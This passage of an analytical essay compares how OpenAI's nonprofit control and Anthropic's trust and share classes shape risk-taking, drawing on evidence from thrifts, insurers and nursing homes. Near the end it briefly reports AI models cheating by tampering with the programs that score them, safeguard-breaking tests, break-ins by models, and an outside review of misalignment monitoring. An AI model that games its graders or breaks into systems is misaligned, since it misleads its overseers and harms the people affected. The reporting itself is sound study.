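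Ending the caps restored investors' incentive to back long shots but removed most of the Foundation's, because the Foundation gave up most of the value of a very large success and gained a stake in ordinary ones. In the example with the 400-fold gamble, 26% of the shares would be worth 5.2 times the original investment under the safe plan and 10.4 times under the gamble. If the gamble had only a 4% chance of success, the shares would be worth 4.2 times the investment, so the Foundation would now refuse it, as any other shareholder would.

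The warrant restores some of the nonprofit's incentive to gamble. It gives the Foundation extra shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the number of shares increases with the price. Suppose the warrant were worth a tenth of any increase in OpenAI's value beyond $5 trillion, which is ten times the deal's valuation of $500 billion. A safe plan would leave the company worth $4.5 trillion at the end, while a gamble would have a 20% chance of making it worth $20 trillion and would otherwise destroy it, for an average of $4 trillion. The Foundation's existing shares would be worth $1.17 trillion under the safe plan and an average of $1.04 trillion under the gamble, but the warrant would raise the average under the gamble to $1.34 trillion. As in 2019, a financially minded nonprofit would then favor the gamble more than the other shareholders would.

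### What the Foundation can do

The Foundation owns 26% of the company but controls it through special shares called Class N. Under a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), only the holder of those shares can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or issue more Class N shares. The Foundation could give up the Class N shares, but it must tell the attorney general at least 21 days before agreeing to any change of control or any weakening of the shares' rights.

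The company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. This rule is stricter than the usual legal requirement that public benefit corporations balance those interests against their mission. A safety committee of the Foundation's board can require precautions and can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

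Directors who follow these rules may have to give up large gains for the Foundation. In the earlier example of a developer that skips safety tests, the owners gained $9 billion on average. The Foundation's share would be about $2.3 billion, nearly a tenth of its initial $25 billion commitment to health and resilience. But the memorandum does not define a safety issue, so directors who treated the release date as a commercial matter could still consider the money.

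At closing, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also served on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings as an observer. Every other member of his committee therefore had duties to both organisations. Both attorneys general required that, within a year, a second director serve only the Foundation. California also required annual training for directors who sit on both boards, and regular meetings with its own staff.

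The power to halt one release may be easier to use than the power to dismiss a chief executive. Staff would have to wait for a product instead of losing a leader, and a halt needn't threaten a share sale. Microsoft also lost its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing in the 2025 deal, which would make it harder for Microsoft to stop the company from operating. A halt that lasted for months while rivals moved ahead would be harder to sustain, because staff could again leave for a competitor that was still releasing models.

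The attorneys general could step in if the Foundation stopped using its powers. Not For Private Gain quotes Kathy Jennings of Delaware warning that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". Delaware law makes her the representative of the nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. Her office and California's have already changed OpenAI's plans, while the change the board made in 2023 lasted only five days. But those plans were for a transaction that the two offices could examine for a year. OpenAI might have to make the technical judgement of whether a model is safe to release within weeks.

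### The Musk lawsuit

Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder and early donor, sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and others had betrayed the nonprofit's mission by commercialising its technology with Microsoft. He sought $134 billion in damages, according to The Decoder (2026). He also wanted Altman removed from the board and OpenAI's for-profit status ended, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations had come with no conditions and that the company had needed to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. Musk owned a rival developer by then, so he stood to gain from a ruling that damaged OpenAI.

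In May 2026, a federal jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict. The jury answered only questions about the deadline, so the case did not settle whether OpenAI's leaders had broken any promise. Musk said he would appeal, but Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, thought that such findings can be appealed only in very rare circumstances. The outcome removed the most direct legal threat to OpenAI's new structure.

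### Fundraising and the delayed listing

In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing but gave no date and warned that it might "be a while" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). In September, Altman ruled out a listing in 2026. He called it an "ill-advised moment to go public", given the public alarm about AI safety that had followed a researcher's resignation from Anthropic. He also said OpenAI felt no pressure to list (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*).

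Investors' reluctance may also have played a part. In September, OpenAI had hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported on 1 December that OpenAI had cut this to no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because demand fell short, and that the listing was now expected in the first half of 2027. OpenAI raised $11 billion in November, which left even this smaller round incomplete, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026). Removing the profit caps did not end OpenAI's dependence on new investors, each of whom has a chance to set conditions, as SoftBank did.

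If OpenAI went public, it would have dispersed shareholders like those in Hart and Zingales's theory. The takeover threat that drives amoral drift in their theory would be weak as long as the Foundation kept its Class N shares, because a hostile bidder who bought up the ordinary stock still could not appoint any directors. Staff could sell their shares on the market, so a boardroom dispute would no longer put one long-awaited sale at risk. But the dispute would move the share price within minutes, and everyone who still held stock would see how much the board's decision had cost them.

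## Anthropic's benefit corporation and trust

Anthropic is a benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh other goals against profit, and it created a trust to choose most of those directors. It has never capped its investors' profits. Neither the legal form nor the trust changes what a share pays, so any restraint on risk-taking has to come from the people in charge.

### What Delaware law asks of directors

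Like OpenAI, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. In its prospectus, Anthropic described its public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good.

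The law doesn't set how much weight each of these should get. Suppose a plan brings shareholders an average gain of *G* and does other people an average harm of *H*, and directors give each dollar of harm a weight of *w*. They will approve the plan if

*G* > *w* × *H*

In the earlier example of a developer that skipped safety tests, the owners gained $9 billion on average and everyone else lost $10 billion. Directors would approve that plan only if *w* were below 0.9. A board would breach its duty if it ignored the harm, but it could defend a weight of 0.5 about as easily as a weight of 2.

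Judges would be unlikely to interfere either way. Under the business judgment rule, American courts generally don't second-guess decisions that directors make in good faith, on adequate information and without a conflict of interest. Delaware's benefit corporation statute similarly provides that informed and disinterested directors meet the balancing duty unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment" would approve their decision. Owning shares doesn't by itself create a conflict of interest, so Dario Amodei wouldn't lose this protection just because he holds a stake of roughly $20 billion.

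Only shareholders can sue over how the directors balance profit against other interests. They must hold at least 2% of the company's shares or, if it is listed, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. A 2% stake in Anthropic was worth about $19 billion at its last private valuation. Since the listing, $2 million in shares has been enough, which is about 24,100 shares at the offer price. Many pension funds could now sue, including universal owners worried about damage to their other holdings, but so could a shareholder who thought the directors had given profit too little weight.

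Accident victims can still sue Anthropic for damages, but they have no claim against its directors for neglecting the public benefit. They also have no attorney general to represent them, whereas Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of OpenAI's Foundation.

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company have much of the same freedom in practice. The business judgment rule would protect them if they refused to skip the safety tests on the grounds that caution serves shareholders in the long run. The difference is clearest when a company is for sale. Ordinary directors must seek the best price once they have decided to sell control. Directors of a benefit corporation may accept a lower offer from a buyer they consider safer, though benefit status seldom requires such restraint.

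Delaware also requires public benefit corporations to report to shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years, but it doesn't require an outside audit. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is the first of what the company says will be annual reports. In it, the company assesses its own progress towards five goals it chose, starting with solving the technical problems of AI safety. The report ends with a commentary from the trust.

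### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which exists to pursue a purpose rather than to benefit named people. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trustees hold special Class T stock, which at first let them elect one of five directors. That number was to rise to two and then three over time or as Anthropic reached certain fundraising milestones. Raising more money could therefore strengthen the trust as well as bring in new investors.

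The trustees also receive advance notice of some major decisions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a forum post based on the company's charter, cites the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as an example. The notice gives the trustees time to object through the directors they have chosen.

Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The other members in October 2026 were Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. None of them is known mainly for work on AI safety. In his reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz described the trust as a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

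When it appointed Bernanke, Anthropic (2026) said that trustees hold no equity in the company, so they gain nothing from a long shot that succeeds, unlike OpenAI's nonprofit under the 2019 profit caps. A trustee may still hope for a job at the company. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the fifth seat became vacant in August when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. His move doesn't show that the prospect of a job influenced him as a trustee, but a waiting period before such moves would remove the doubt.

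The trust has also been slow to use its main power. By October 2026 it could fill four of the board's seven seats, but loops found that one of the four had been vacant since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, so the trust's directors couldn't outvote the others. Dario Amodei, one of the shareholders' choices, could also break a tie as chief executive.

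Under the 2023 design, the company and groups of shareholders who had held enough stock for long enough could sue the trustees for neglecting their duties, but the public could not, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The trustees and the board could change most of the trust's terms by agreement. Anthropic's own account of the trust also described a "failsafe" that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change it without the trustees' consent. The company presented this as a way to correct mistakes in an experimental structure, but it also let people with money at stake weaken the body meant to restrain them.

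### Who votes in the listed company

Anthropic did not publish the trust agreement until October 2026, when it filed the agreement with its prospectus. The filing also set out the five classes of stock the company would have after going public.

| Class | Main holders | Share in profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and staff | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
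| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires one |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | No | 50.1% on general matters |
| T | The trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than founders | No | Limited matters only |

The founders' single Class F share decides who fills the board seats that the trust doesn't control. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use it, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Public shareholders could therefore decide an election if the founders disagreed. Dario Amodei would have more influence than his own shares gave him, because two charities that own stock have irrevocably given him their votes, according to contracts filed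 with the prospectus and described by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

The Class F share disappears once fewer than three founders have belonged to the holding company for 90 days. Anthropic's board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. This would slow a hostile takeover, and a bidder still couldn't replace the trust's directors. For now, buying every Class A share would give a bidder no control of the company. That removes the takeover threat that Hart and Zingales blamed for listed companies dropping their social commitments.

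Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the trust. This limit matters more in a crisis. If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei over a safety dispute, Anthropic's staff and the remaining founders might be able to reverse the decision under the company's own rules, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to reverse a similar decision in 2023. The trust is therefore a stronger check on outside investors than on the founders.

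### Profits, capital and staff

The structure leaves investors' financial incentive to take risks unchanged, but it changes who can act on that incentive. Class A and Class N shares still give their owners an uncapped share of whatever remains after debts, and limited liability still applies. An investor who wanted Anthropic to skip safety tests could complain or sell shares, but couldn't elect a board that would skip them.

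Investors can also apply pressure because the company needs money. Anthropic can issue new Class A shares without reducing the founders' 50.1% of the votes, so it doesn't have to borrow to protect their control, but investors can refuse to buy the shares. To raise $50 billion at the offer price, it would have to sell about 600 million of them. If it delayed a model and the share price halved, it would have to sell about 1.2 billion to raise the same amount, and the founders' ownership stakes would shrink along with everyone else's.

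How soon Anthropic will need more money is uncertain. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expected it to burn billions of dollars in its first years as a listed company, but Mowshowitz calculated that it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) found $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure in the filing, so a slowdown in revenue could quickly force the company to raise more money from investors.

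Some of Anthropic's funding depends directly on growth. According to Rijo, Google can make up to $30 billion conditional on revenue targets. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, urged investors to ask whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. At present it probably could, at least with respect to Google's money, because Zinner found that only $10 billion of Google's conditional funding remained after Google bought shares in November, equal to about 4% of Anthropic's cash.

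Anthropic has also arranged to borrow from a supplier, Broadcom, which has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes instead of cash rent for chips. The interest rate is 9%, and Anthropic adds the interest to the debt every quarter instead of paying it, so an unpaid note would double in just under eight years. During what the contract calls a breach period, the rate rises to 13%, at which a note would double in about five and a half years. This debt is small for a trillion-dollar company. But if Anthropic's value collapsed, the debt would keep growing, and shareholders would be increasingly tempted to gamble at Broadcom's expense.

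The structure does little to change employees' financial incentives, since they can lose much of their wealth if the board halts a profitable product. They are still superstakeholders, with both shares and the power to withdraw their work, and Anthropic has now also given them votes through the Class E stock. Employees who join a rival forfeit that stock, but it carries no right to profits, so they lose only their votes. The forfeiture would not financially deter a mass departure like the one OpenAI's staff threatened.

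### What the founders' pledges do

Each of the seven founders has pledged to give away 80% of their equity in Anthropic. At the offer price, each founder's stake was worth about $20 billion, so each would give away about $16 billion and keep about $4 billion. The pledge weakens the motive of personal enrichment, but its effect on a founder's willingness to take risks depends on how they value the money they give away.

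Suppose a plan has a 90% chance of raising Anthropic's value by 15% and a 10% chance of destroying the company. On average, it raises the value by 3.5%. The founder is averse to risk with money she keeps. Her satisfaction from it grows with its square root, as it did for the founder and manager in earlier examples. But she thinks every dollar she donates does the same amount of good. The table is in billions of dollars, and its last column shows the certain sum she would value as much as the plan.

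| Money at stake | Value if she refuses | Worth of the plan to her |
|---|---|---|
| All $20 billion, kept for herself | 20 | 18.6 |
| The $4 billion she keeps after the pledge | 4 | 3.7 |
| The $16 billion she donates | 16 | 16.6 |

A founder who kept everything for herself would refuse the plan. Cutting her private stake to $4 billion doesn't change that, because her possible gains and losses shrink in the same proportion. But the plan is good for her donations, so a founder who cared mostly about them would accept it. A selfish founder's fear of losing her fortune gives the public some protection, which a pledge can weaken despite its generous motive.

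A donor who cares about other people should also count the harm the plan might do to them. Together the founders would donate about $112 billion, and the plan would raise this by $3.9 billion on average. If the company's failure also did more than $39 billion of harm to others, the average harm would exceed the gain in donations. If the founders believed that a donated dollar does 100 times as much good as a dollar of damage does harm, that threshold would rise to $3.9 trillion, and they should still refuse the plan if failure meant a $10 trillion accident.

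Donors may also have reason to avoid risking the money, because the best charitable projects can absorb only so much, and the last billion dollars may do less good than the first. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, into a Public Benefit Fund, which plans to give to charities and perhaps to workers who lose their jobs to AI. With the founders' pledges, roughly $180 billion of planned giving would depend on the survival of one company. A founder who wanted to protect that giving should dislike a plan with a 10% chance of ruin, even if it raised the expected donation.

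This reason for caution would weaken once the charities had received and sold their shares. The founders would keep control, because their votes come from the Class F share. Lichtenberg noted that each founder could give away 98% of their stock and still have a say in how to use the Class F share. A founder who did so would have about $400 million left in the company at the offer price. Her reputation, her beliefs about AI and her wish to keep running Anthropic would then probably influence her decisions much more than the share price.

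### The case for founder control

Anthropic has long argued that powerful AI is coming whether or not it takes part, so the world is better off with safety-minded developers at the frontier. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei said on the day of the listing that an "obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of the company from the start. In the prospectus, the company described its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". On this view, founder control and benefit status let Anthropic accept lower profits for safety without fearing a takeover or a successful shareholder lawsuit.

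That argument is reasonable if Anthropic's models are safer and its rivals would build equally capable ones anyway, but dangerous if Anthropic overestimates how safe its models are. In Tan's model, a developer that thinks its own AI is safer than a rival's has more reason to deploy first. No voting arrangement can correct that mistake if the voters share it.

Mowshowitz thought the prospectus showed that Anthropic was less willing to make sacrifices for safety than its reputation suggests. By his reading, Anthropic's central business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. It would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but would slow development only if the rest of the industry did too. An industry-wide agreement would be more effective than one company slowing down alone, but the commitment leaves the pressure to race in place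 until others agree.

Other critics doubt that good intentions are enough. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, wrote that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asked who would get to say no if the mission and profits conflicted. Formally, the board would, and it has a safety and risk committee whose two members in October were the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. The trustees can replace most of the directors, but Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, pointed out that the prospectus rules out any role for them in daily management or setting strategy. OpenAI's safety committee has more direct power because it can halt a release itself.

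The law professor Jesse Fried worries about the opposite problem, that such guardians answer to nobody. In Fortune (2026), he criticised the independent board that the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's kept after the consumer goods group Unilever bought it, because its members could damage Unilever and "couldn't easily be removed". Seven American states sold almost $1 billion of pension holdings in Unilever. Anthropic's trustees own no shares, so they would also lose no money by being too cautious. But a guardian whom investors could easily dismiss would do little to resist their pressure, so some insulation is unavoidable. The founders are harder to defend on this ground because they both manage the company and control most of its general votes.

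Stock market investors have not shunned companies with this kind of founder control. According to figures Lichtenberg took from the finance professor Jay Ritter, technology companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years after listing, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The figures don't show that founder control improves results, because founders of unusually promising companies may be better able to insist on keeping control. They also measure only what shareholders earned, not how the companies affected anyone else.

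### How xAI dropped its benefit status

A company's controllers can also abandon benefit status. Elon Musk set up xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, committed to having a positive effect on society and the environment. The Decoder reported that Nevada required a yearly assessment by an outsider, which made its rules stricter than Delaware's in that respect. xAI gave up the status in May 2024, while Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI over OpenAI's mission, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. The press did not report the change until the following year.

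Anthropic could not drop its benefit corporation status so quietly. Under Delaware's general rules, the board would have to propose the change and holders of a majority of the votes would have to approve it. The founders, with 50.1% of the votes, could block it. To pass it, they would need either the support of the board, where the trust chooses most of the directors, or enough support from employees to overrule the trust.

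## Evidence on whether ownership form changes risk-taking

Too few companies train frontier models for a statistical test of whether a trust, a nonprofit parent or benefit corporation status makes a developer more careful. Banking, insurance and health care provide better data because many organisations in those industries do similar work under different kinds of owners.

### Thrifts with and without shareholders

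American thrifts, which include savings and loan associations, specialise in home loans. Some are stock thrifts, owned by shareholders, and others are mutuals, owned by their depositors. A stock thrift's shareholders keep the profits if risky lending succeeds, but deposit insurance covers much of the loss if the thrift fails. A mutual's depositors are both its lenders and its owners, so they can't gain as owners at their own expense as lenders. Depositors rarely vote in practice, and a mutual's managers have little reason to gamble, because they own no shares and would lose their jobs if the thrift failed.

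*Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry* (Esty, 1997) compared stock and mutual thrifts during the crisis of 1982 to 1988. Profits varied more at stock thrifts. Mutuals that converted to stock ownership put more money into risky assets, and their profits became more variable. In *A case study of organizational form and risk shifting* (Esty, 1997), Esty followed two thrifts that had been similar before 1983. One adopted a riskier strategy, but only after converting to stock ownership. It eventually failed, though it made large payouts to its controlling shareholders.

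Thrifts did not convert at random. Managers who already wanted to take more risk had a reason to convert their thrifts, and regulators encouraged conversions to bring new money into a troubled industry, as Balla, Prescott and Rosenberger note in *Organizational Form and Thrift Risk During the US Housing Boom and Bust* (2025). The change in ownership form may therefore explain only part of the change in risk-taking.

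Balla and colleagues studied 1,160 thrifts, each with less than $10 billion in assets, during the later housing crisis. From 2007 to 2013, 11.5% of the stock thrifts failed, compared with 2.3% of the mutuals. Part of this gap reflected differences in capital, earnings, loans and local economic conditions. After adjusting for these, Balla and colleagues estimated that a thrift with average characteristics had a 2.5% chance of failing, and that treating every mutual as a stock thrift would raise this to 4.4%.

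The adjustment may hide some of the effect of ownership, because owners influence which loans a thrift makes. Loans for construction and land development were the only type that predicted failure, and stock thrifts increased these loans' share of their assets by about 1.8 percentage points more than mutuals did during the boom before the crisis. However, mutuals no longer looked significantly safer on a measure based on capital and the steadiness of earnings once Balla and colleagues corrected for thrifts that had closed or merged before the boom ended.

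Sixty-seven of the mutuals had sold minority stakes to outside investors. They resembled OpenAI and Anthropic more than an ordinary mutual does, since outsiders supplied money without gaining control. Only one failed, whereas about eight would have failed at the stock thrifts' rate. They had grown faster and lent more for construction than mutuals generally, though not as fast or as much as stock thrifts. Outside money may have led them to take somewhat more risk, but 67 thrifts are too few to measure this well.

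The comparison with AI companies is limited because a mutual's owners are the people who would otherwise be its creditors, while OpenAI and Anthropic still have shareholders who are separate from the people an accident might hurt. The two companies' staff also own valuable shares, unlike the managers of most mutuals.

### Insurers, foundations and nursing homes

Lamm-Tennant and Starks (1993), in *Stock versus Mutual Ownership Structures*, found a similar pattern among American property and liability insurers. They measured risk by the variation in an insurer's loss ratio (the share of premiums it spends on claims), which was higher at insurers owned by shareholders than at mutuals, which are owned by their policyholders. Shareholder-owned insurers also did relatively more business in riskier states and types of insurance. This need not be risk shifting, because a company that can sell shares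 after a bad year is better placed to insure against hurricanes than one that has to rebuild its capital from profits. Some specialisation would therefore make sense even if owners bore all the losses.

Foundation-owned companies are closer in structure to OpenAI. In Denmark, foundations control several large businesses, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug company Novo Nordisk. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that foundation-owned Danish companies borrowed less and survived longer than others. But founders who hand a company to a foundation may already have been unusually patient, so foundation ownership may not explain the difference. A financially cautious company may also still put outsiders at risk.

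Nursing homes provide evidence about physical harm. *Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes* (Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 82 studies. All statistically significant differences favoured nonprofit homes in 40 studies and for-profit homes in three. Nonprofit homes had 11% more or better-qualified staff, and their residents had 9% lower odds of pressure sores. If 10% of residents in for-profit homes had sores, about 9.2% in nonprofit homes would. Nonprofit homes also used physical restraints less and had fewer failures found by inspectors, but these differences could have been due to chance.

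The advantage is modest, and some of it may reflect differences between the residents. Nursing homes also get frequent feedback, since staff and inspectors can see pressure sores, but an AI developer might operate for years without learning whether it has prevented a catastrophe.

### Cautious founders may choose cautious forms

Companies with different legal forms can differ greatly in risk-taking even if the form itself has no effect. Suppose half of all founders are cautious. Cautious founders choose a mission-driven form 80% of the time, and other founders do so 20% of the time. When a model looks dangerous, cautious founders delay its release 60% of the time and others 10%, whatever form they have chosen. Companies with mission-driven forms would then delay 50% of dangerous releases, and ordinary companies 20%, but forcing an ordinary company to adopt a mission-driven form would not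 change how often it delays them.

Researchers can avoid this problem by studying firms that cannot freely choose their ownership structure. *Does Ownership Affect Bank Profitability* notes that some banks cannot freely adopt the structure that would suit them best, so differences in their behaviour are less likely to reflect such a choice. AI founders can choose their company's structure, and Anthropic's founders helped create the trust that is supposed to restrain them.

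An ownership form that has no effect on risk-taking while cautious founders are in charge might still matter later if it preserved their policies under new leaders. Anthropic's founders still control the company, so this has not yet been tested there.

### How the AI developers score

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine developers in July. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, collected evidence on 37 indicators, and seven outside experts assigned the grades. Overall scores run from 0 to 4.3.

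| Developer | Legal form | Overall score | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Benefit corporation with a trust | 2.66 | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | Benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Part of an ordinary company | 2.01 | C− | D |
| Meta | Ordinary company | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | Ordinary company | 0.88 | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Ordinary company | 0.87 | D− | F |
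| xAI | Part of SpaceX, formerly a benefit corporation | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | Ordinary company | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | Ordinary company | 0.33 | F | F |

The two companies with mission-driven forms came first and second. If legal form were unrelated to the scores, the chance of those two taking the top two places out of nine would be 1 in 36. But the nine also differ in other ways, including home country, budget and how advanced their models are. The chance rises to 1 in 10 when the comparison is limited to the five American-owned developers, and to 1 in 3 when it is limited to the three leaders. Google DeepMind scored much closer to OpenAI than to Mistral, although it and Mistral are both ordinary for-profit businesses.

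The ratings are also partly circular, because one of the four governance indicators gives companies credit for a legal structure that puts safety ahead of profit. Removing the governance grades makes little difference to the ranking, with Anthropic scoring about 2.6, OpenAI 2.3 and Google DeepMind 2.1. A bigger problem is that the evidence came mostly from companies' own publications and survey answers, so the index rewards openness and can miss secret practices, good or bad.

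Tests of the models themselves avoid that problem. In July 2026, the research group FAR.AI tried to break the safeguards meant to stop four leading models from helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported that the safeguards on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held, while those on Google's and xAI's did not.

The security firm Gray Swan measures how often models cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the program that scores them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the seven models that cheated least all came from those two companies. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Gray Swan is not fully independent of OpenAI, because its co-founder Zico Kolter chairs OpenAI's safety committee.

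Ownership can't explain most of the variation in these results. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the cheating rate of another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, at 8.0%, so two models with the same owner differ by almost 55 percentage points. Customers also dislike agents that cheat, so any developer has a commercial reason to fix the problem. Good test results did not prevent the July 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

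### Weaker pledges and worried staff

Mission-driven forms do not seem to have protected safety commitments from competition. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI and Anthropic, which have such forms, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause development on their own if their models approached certain danger levels, as had the ordinary companies Google DeepMind and Meta. Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework also lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) suggested that voluntary safety rules had begun to weaken before governments had a durable replacement ready.

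A board that sincerely cared about safety could have made the same change because, as in Tan's model, pausing alone achieves little if a rival will deploy anyway. But a board that cared only about profit would give the same reason, so the change doesn't show which motive prevailed. It does show that legal form was not enough to keep the pledges in place. Companies such as DeepSeek and Mistral had no comparable safety frameworks to weaken, so the lack of a similar retreat doesn't make them look better.

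Anthropic's score barely moved after the change, from 2.67 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) to 2.66 seven months later. Its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B− because reviewers still found its framework the most detailed, although one thought its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". A high score is therefore weak evidence that a company would keep a costly promise.

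METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, was more critical of Anthropic's safeguards. Its October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* examined the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (pursuing goals their developers did not intend). METR tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. It judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting outsiders see unflattering evidence, but a safety case that depends on limited abilities will weaken as the models improve.

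Some employees have also lost confidence in OpenAI and Anthropic. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers left both companies with public warnings in February. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither company was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, then left OpenAI and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

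In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at both companies doubted whether their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problems were fixable, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but added that keeping a model internal did not make it safe.

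These accounts come from people with inside knowledge, and they count against the idea that a mission-driven form is enough to prevent excessive risk-taking. But they are a poor basis for ranking companies, because a company that recruits people who worry about catastrophe will have more staff who resign over that risk. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, so xAI may have had fewer people likely to leave in protest.

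### Releases that companies held back

In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software. The model could find unknown security flaws and write working attacks without human help, in some cases for less than $50 a run. Anthropic released a safeguarded model of the same class, Fable 5, to the public in June. Anthropic presumably gave up sales in the meantime, which makes the restriction better evidence of caution than a written policy.

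But ordinary owners might have made the same decision. Suppose open sales would have brought in $2 billion over those two months, about 0.2% of the $965 billion at which investors valued Anthropic in its last private round. Shareholders who cared only about money would give that up if an open release raised the chance of destroying the company by more than about 0.2 percentage points. The restricted release also let Anthropic show important customers what the model could do.

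Governments caused some of the later restrictions. Within days of Fable 5's release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend it, citing national security. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request. These episodes show little about how either company's owners would have behaved on their own.

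Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is stronger evidence that the company will sometimes give up money on principle. It refused to allow unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract. Yet when Dario Amodei was later asked about the model's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used it. He maintained that the military had not crossed the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision.

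### The decision that would be most telling

Anthropic's managers might have restricted Mythos Preview and refused the Pentagon's terms even without a trust. Separating the structure's effect from the founders' preferences would require a case in which a trust or nonprofit board imposed a large cost against the wishes of investors and management. For example, directors chosen by Anthropic's trust might block a release that the founders wanted, or OpenAI's safety committee might keep a finished model off the market for months while Google sold a similar one. Such a case would be especially informative if no government had ordered the delay and the share price fell on the news, which would suggest that shareholders had preferred a release.

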